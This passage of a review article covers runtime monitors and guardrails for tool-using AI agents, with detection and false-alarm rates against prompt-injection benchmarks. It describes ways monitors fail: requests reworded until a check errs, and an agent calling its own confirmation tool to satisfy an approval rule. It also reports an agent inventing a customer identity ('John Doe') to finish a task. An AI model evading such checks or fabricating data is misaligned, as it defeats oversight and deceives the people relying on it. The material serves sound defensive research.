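| AgentSpec | rules with triggers and responses | no guarantee of enforcement |
| FORGE | Datalog | enforcement by design, if the wrappers see everything and the facts are true |
| Agent-C | temporal rules in first-order logic | the algorithm, on paper |
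| ProbGuard | temporal logic over a learned chain | the error in the probability, given enough suitable runs |
| VeriGuard | formal specification of a policy program | the policy program |
| Cedar | access rules | a model in Lean, against which developers test the real engine |
| VeriMon | temporal logic with data and time limits | the algorithm, in a theorem prover that also generates the code |
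| CopilotVerifier | streams | the compiled code of each monitor, before optimisation |

All eight have a precise policy or specification. Only the last two connect a machine-checked proof to the monitor's running code, and neither was built for AI agents. Palumbo and colleagues would like to add time limits to FORGE in the style of metric first-order temporal logic, which VeriMon already checks.

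### Does Vassilev's argument apply to actions?

In 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that seems to threaten all such systems. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, but it gives attackers no method for finding that prompt. Vassilev concludes that companies should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continuously and prepare to limit the damage, so that breaking a system costs more than attackers can spend.

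FORGE and Agent-C assume that some prompts can make a model disregard its rules. They claim that a monitor outside the model will keep a forbidden call from running even if the model attempts it. A monitor whose only rule is to refuse every deletion is a simple counterexample to any broader reading of the result, because no prompt can get a deletion through it, provided that all deletions pass through the monitor.

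Gödel's theorem is similarly limited. It applies to consistent systems of axioms that can express a certain amount of arithmetic, and some simpler theories are both consistent and complete. Vassilev's argument, in Help Net Security's account, likewise depends on the richness of human language, which gives an attacker unlimited ways to disguise a harmful request. A call such as delete(9) can't be disguised this way, because the monitor compares a number with a list of approvals.

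But many useful policies depend on the meaning of text. FORGE's provenance policy depends on whether the user asked for a deletion, and its airline policy on the customer's reason for cancelling. The first check reads only the user's request, so an instruction hidden in a document cannot influence it. In a shop or an airline, however, the user may be the attacker and can keep rewording the request until the check gives the wrong answer. The hotel recommendations that got past FORGE were also text, as is an email asking a colleague to delete file 9. Vassilev's warning probably holds for such decisions, wherever the check takes place. Engineers can reduce this risk by basing the most important rules on things an attacker cannot reword, such as a signed approval, an account number or the owner recorded in a database.

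## What monitors caught and cost when tested on AI agents

Before a company lets a monitor block its agents' actions, it needs to know how many attacks the rules would catch and how many harmless runs they would interrupt. It can estimate both by replaying recorded runs through the monitor. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using thousands of public recordings and MonPoly, the log checker on which VeriMon is based.

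### Five generic rules

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with policies tailored to the benchmark. Kekatos and colleagues instead wanted rules that would suit any agent. All five of their rules have the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", and the risky actions are

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection, such as a lock;
- moving money;
- sending data to someone;
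- changing a setting or operating a device.

The first rule, for example, is

□∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". This is the deletion rule again, extended to other destructive actions.

The rules don't mention particular tools, so a program first turns each recorded tool call into an event based on the tool's name. A call counts as destructive if the name contains "delete" or "purge", and as an approval if it contains "confirm" or "approve". Calls that only read data produce no event.

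Most of the recordings come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Palumbo and colleagues also used, has four suites of tasks covering banking, travel, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar. Its developers publish the recorded runs of many models and label each attack as successful or not. STAC consists of 483 chains of tool calls in which the individual steps look harmless and the last one completes the attack.

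In STAC's chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The first two calls produce no events, the third produces an approval event and the fourth a destructive action event. MonPoly reports no violation because the approval comes before the destructive action. Chain 0 produces a single event, an export, and MonPoly reports a violation because no approval precedes it.

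Every chain in STAC is an attack, so MonPoly missed one when it raised no alarm on chain 395. The agent called the confirmation tool itself, and the event MonPoly receives doesn't include whether a person agreed. A rule that accepted only approvals signed by a person would not have this weakness.

MonPoly flagged the last step in 347 of the 483 chains (71.8%). Most of the chains it missed end in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter.

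On AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues focused on runs with GPT-4o as the agent. Of 6,680 attacks, 1,931 succeeded, and the rules flagged 1,354 of these (70.1%). In 1,012 cases an alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier, so an enforcing monitor would have intervened in time. However, some of these early alarms may have been about a step of the user's own task.

### False alarms

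The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, a benign firing rate of 29.3%. This estimate is rough because there were so few harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, 10 of which contain a successful attack. At the AgentDojo rates, the rules would flag 7 of the attacks and about 290 of the 990 harmless runs. Reviewers would read about 42 alarms for every attack they found. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

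The averages hide large differences between the suites:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking suite, attackers and most users want the agent to do the same thing, which is send money. The rules flag nearly every attack there because they flag nearly everything the agent does. GPT-4o's results were not unusual. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

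A benign firing rate is only a rough guide to how much enforcement would disrupt an agent's work. It is the share of benign runs in which the monitor would have intervened at least once, and nobody reran those tasks to find out whether the agent could still have finished them. An alarm delays a task by a few seconds if a user can approve a payment with one click, but it may keep the agent from finishing the task at all if it is working overnight with nobody available.

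Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which rules about types of action can't detect.

### Why a proved monitor does no better

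The main reason for the false alarms is that AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. Each run has exactly one message from the user, which states the task, and after that the agent works alone. None of the benchmark's 68 tools asks for permission. The condition ◆approved(a) is therefore always false, and the first rule shrinks to

□∀a. ¬destructive(a)

or "never do anything destructive". The other four rules shrink in the same way. What remains of the temporal logic is a list of risky actions, and a simple keyword filter would give the same verdicts.

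Proving the monitor correct doesn't prevent these false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues also ran the STAC chains through VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and through DejaVu, which uses a different method. Both flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly. VeriMon's theorem guarantees that each reported violation violates the formula, and a harmless bank transfer without a recorded approval does violate it. VeriMon would therefore raise the same false alarms on the AgentDojo events as any other correct monitor.

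VeriMon's proof also doesn't cover the program that turns tool calls into events, which had two bugs. Its list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", but "ack" also appears in the tool name "invite_user_to_slack". As a result, the program counted 595 calls to Slack tools as approvals, and each one stopped all the rules from firing for the rest of its run. The program also treated looking up past transactions as moving money. Fixing both bugs raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly lowered the benign firing rate.

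To find out whether better extraction would help, Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages in STAC for permission in plain English. They found it before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. Permission was much more common in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Its policies require the agent to ask before changing a customer's data, and the user gives permission before such a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%). Approvals can therefore be recorded, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. A fair test of the five rules would need a benchmark with both τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks.

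### Rules that use more of the record

The recordings contain some useful history even without approvals. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. To tell the two runs apart, a rule about the last call must also refer to what the agent saw earlier.

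They therefore wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule for the workspace suite flags an email only if the address has never appeared in a field such as a calendar entry's list of participants.

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| banking | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
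| banking | payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| workspace | any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| workspace | email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Each row covers a single rule, so the figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, and the appearance of 79.2% in both is a coincidence. For payments, the new rule removes almost half of the false alarms and loses about a ninth of the detections. The comparison for GPT-4o uses only 25 harmless banking runs, but in 700 such runs from many models the new rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the old rule also flags. The remaining false alarms include every first payment to a new supplier, which a company would probably want someone to approve anyway.

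Rules like these work only if the recorded context is itself protected from forgery.

Other rules need information that none of the three attack collections contains. For example, a rule might let the agent export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. The recordings have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test this rule. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after consent. This confirms that the logic can express such a rule, but doesn't show how well it would work on real agents.

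For future benchmarks, they propose recording twelve fields for each event:

- the time, the session and who acted;
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient;
- where the data came from and how far it can be trusted;
- the number of the approval, if there was one;
- the state of the system before and after the action.

Software that runs an agent already has this information when it makes a tool call, so the fields should be easy to record. But adding an approval field to AgentDojo would be useless unless the simulated user were also given a chance to approve actions. Likewise, a company that wants to enforce an approval rule on its own agents has to build a step in which somebody can give approval.

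### The verifier tax

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent must still finish the task in a permitted way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents manage this on τ-bench. It reports that a verifier blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both successfully and safely.

Their verifier was a prompted language model, unlike the formal monitors in the earlier sections. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each. In the simplest setup, the model called tools directly. In the others, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action and checked the proposal. One version of the verifier also had the company's policy in its prompt. If the verifier rejected a proposal, the agent could revise it. After three rejections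 in a row, the agent carried out the last proposal anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

A separate program then searched the finished runs for violations, such as changing an order before identifying the customer. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed, and the share that they completed without any violation:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
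|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without the policy verifier, and adding it raised the rate slightly or left it at zero, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. Agents also completed about as many tasks with the verifier as without it. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Part of that increase came from a planning step that the simplest setup didn't have.

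The 94% figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. In that setting, 93.7% of runs contained invented data, usually a made-up name or customer number. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, the agent changed the order, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

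The verifier's prompt probably explains the apparent conflict between these two percentages. The verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer, because an agent can't identify anyone without searching. It would therefore have approved the search for John Doe, which the program that audited the runs counted as a violation. If so, the verifier was good at catching the violations its prompt described, but it had instructions to approve the most common kind.

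A formal monitor could catch it with a rule, much like the one for payees, that the agent may look up only names and numbers the customer has given. Sah and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a program rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. For the first lookup in a conversation, the check would have to accept identifiers from the customer's messages.

Monitors don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Agent-C raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on τ-bench from 66.1% to 70.6%, according to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They attribute the gain to Agent-C having the model write a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. They also report that household agents under ProbGuard still completed 80.4% of their tasks while behaving unsafely much less often. But FORGE's information-flow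 policy more than halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Any drop in completed tasks seems to depend mostly on how much harmless work the policy forbids and whether the model can find another way to finish. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that models with 9 or 20 billion parameters may be unusually bad at finding another way.

### Translating requirements into formal language

Few companies have staff who can write temporal logic, so many will ask a language model to translate their policies. The most widely cited measurement of how well this works is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests a similar task using planning problems instead of safety rules. A model translates an English description into PDDL, a formal language that describes a problem by its starting state and goal. A conventional planning program can then search for a solution.

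If block 2 is on block 3 and the task is to turn this tower upside down, the correct goal is "block 3 is on block 2". If the model translates the goal as "block 2 is on block 3", the file is still valid PDDL, and the planner solves the problem by doing nothing because block 2 is already there. A test that only checks whether a plan exists would accept this translation. Zuo and colleagues instead compare each translation with a correct one. Their program fills in the facts that a goal leaves implicit, turns both problems into graphs and checks whether the graphs match apart from the objects' names.

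GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but a correct translation in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B had the highest rate of correct translations, 34.2%, after additional training on such translations. The test also included o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2.

These figures need some caution because the models date from 2024 and all the problems come from three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls or paint tiles. Many of the errors were formal slips. The models often declared object types in domains that have none, and they scored much higher when Zuo and colleagues ignored this. A description of dozens of blocks also contains far more detail than a rule such as "no deletion without an approval".

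The newer TLA+ test by Bisharat and colleagues is no more encouraging, because even the strongest model failed most of the tasks. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues cite success rates between 44.4% and 86.1% for the tool NL2Spec, depending on how it handled ambiguous requirements. The tasks are too different for these numbers to predict how often a model would get a company's refund policy right.

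### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents. They rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a medical research scale that runs from "High" to "Very Low". Two claims received "Moderate" and seven received "Very Low", which means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures for those seven.

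The verifier tax is among the seven for three reasons, according to Dantas and colleagues: the study has a single configuration with no confidence interval on its main figures, it covers only customer-service tasks, and nobody has repeated it. The PDDL translation scores got the same rating on the same criteria, as did some of the most favourable results for monitors, including Agent-C's 100% conformance and ProbGuard's early warnings.

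The survey describes the verifier tax as a reduction in safe success, but in the original study safe success did not fall when Sah and colleagues added the policy verifier. The survey also explains the invented identifiers as attempts to get around a block. But the search for John Doe happened in a run without a verifier, so at least some of this behaviour has another cause.

The survey has weaknesses, most of which Dantas and colleagues acknowledge. One person selected the studies. When three of the authors later repeated part of the selection, they agreed on 32 of 37 papers but also found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. The authors also started each rating at "High" and subtracted points, whereas GRADE normally starts at "Low" for studies that are not randomised experiments. If they had started at "Low", no claim would have reached "Moderate".

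The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues appeared after the survey's search in May 2026 and has no rating. It covers more benchmarks and models than the verifier-tax study and reports confidence intervals. But its tasks are also simulated, and a recorded agent cannot react to a refusal. In a live test, the agent could respond to an alarm by asking the user for permission, and researchers could count how many of the 36 flagged harmless tasks actually failed.
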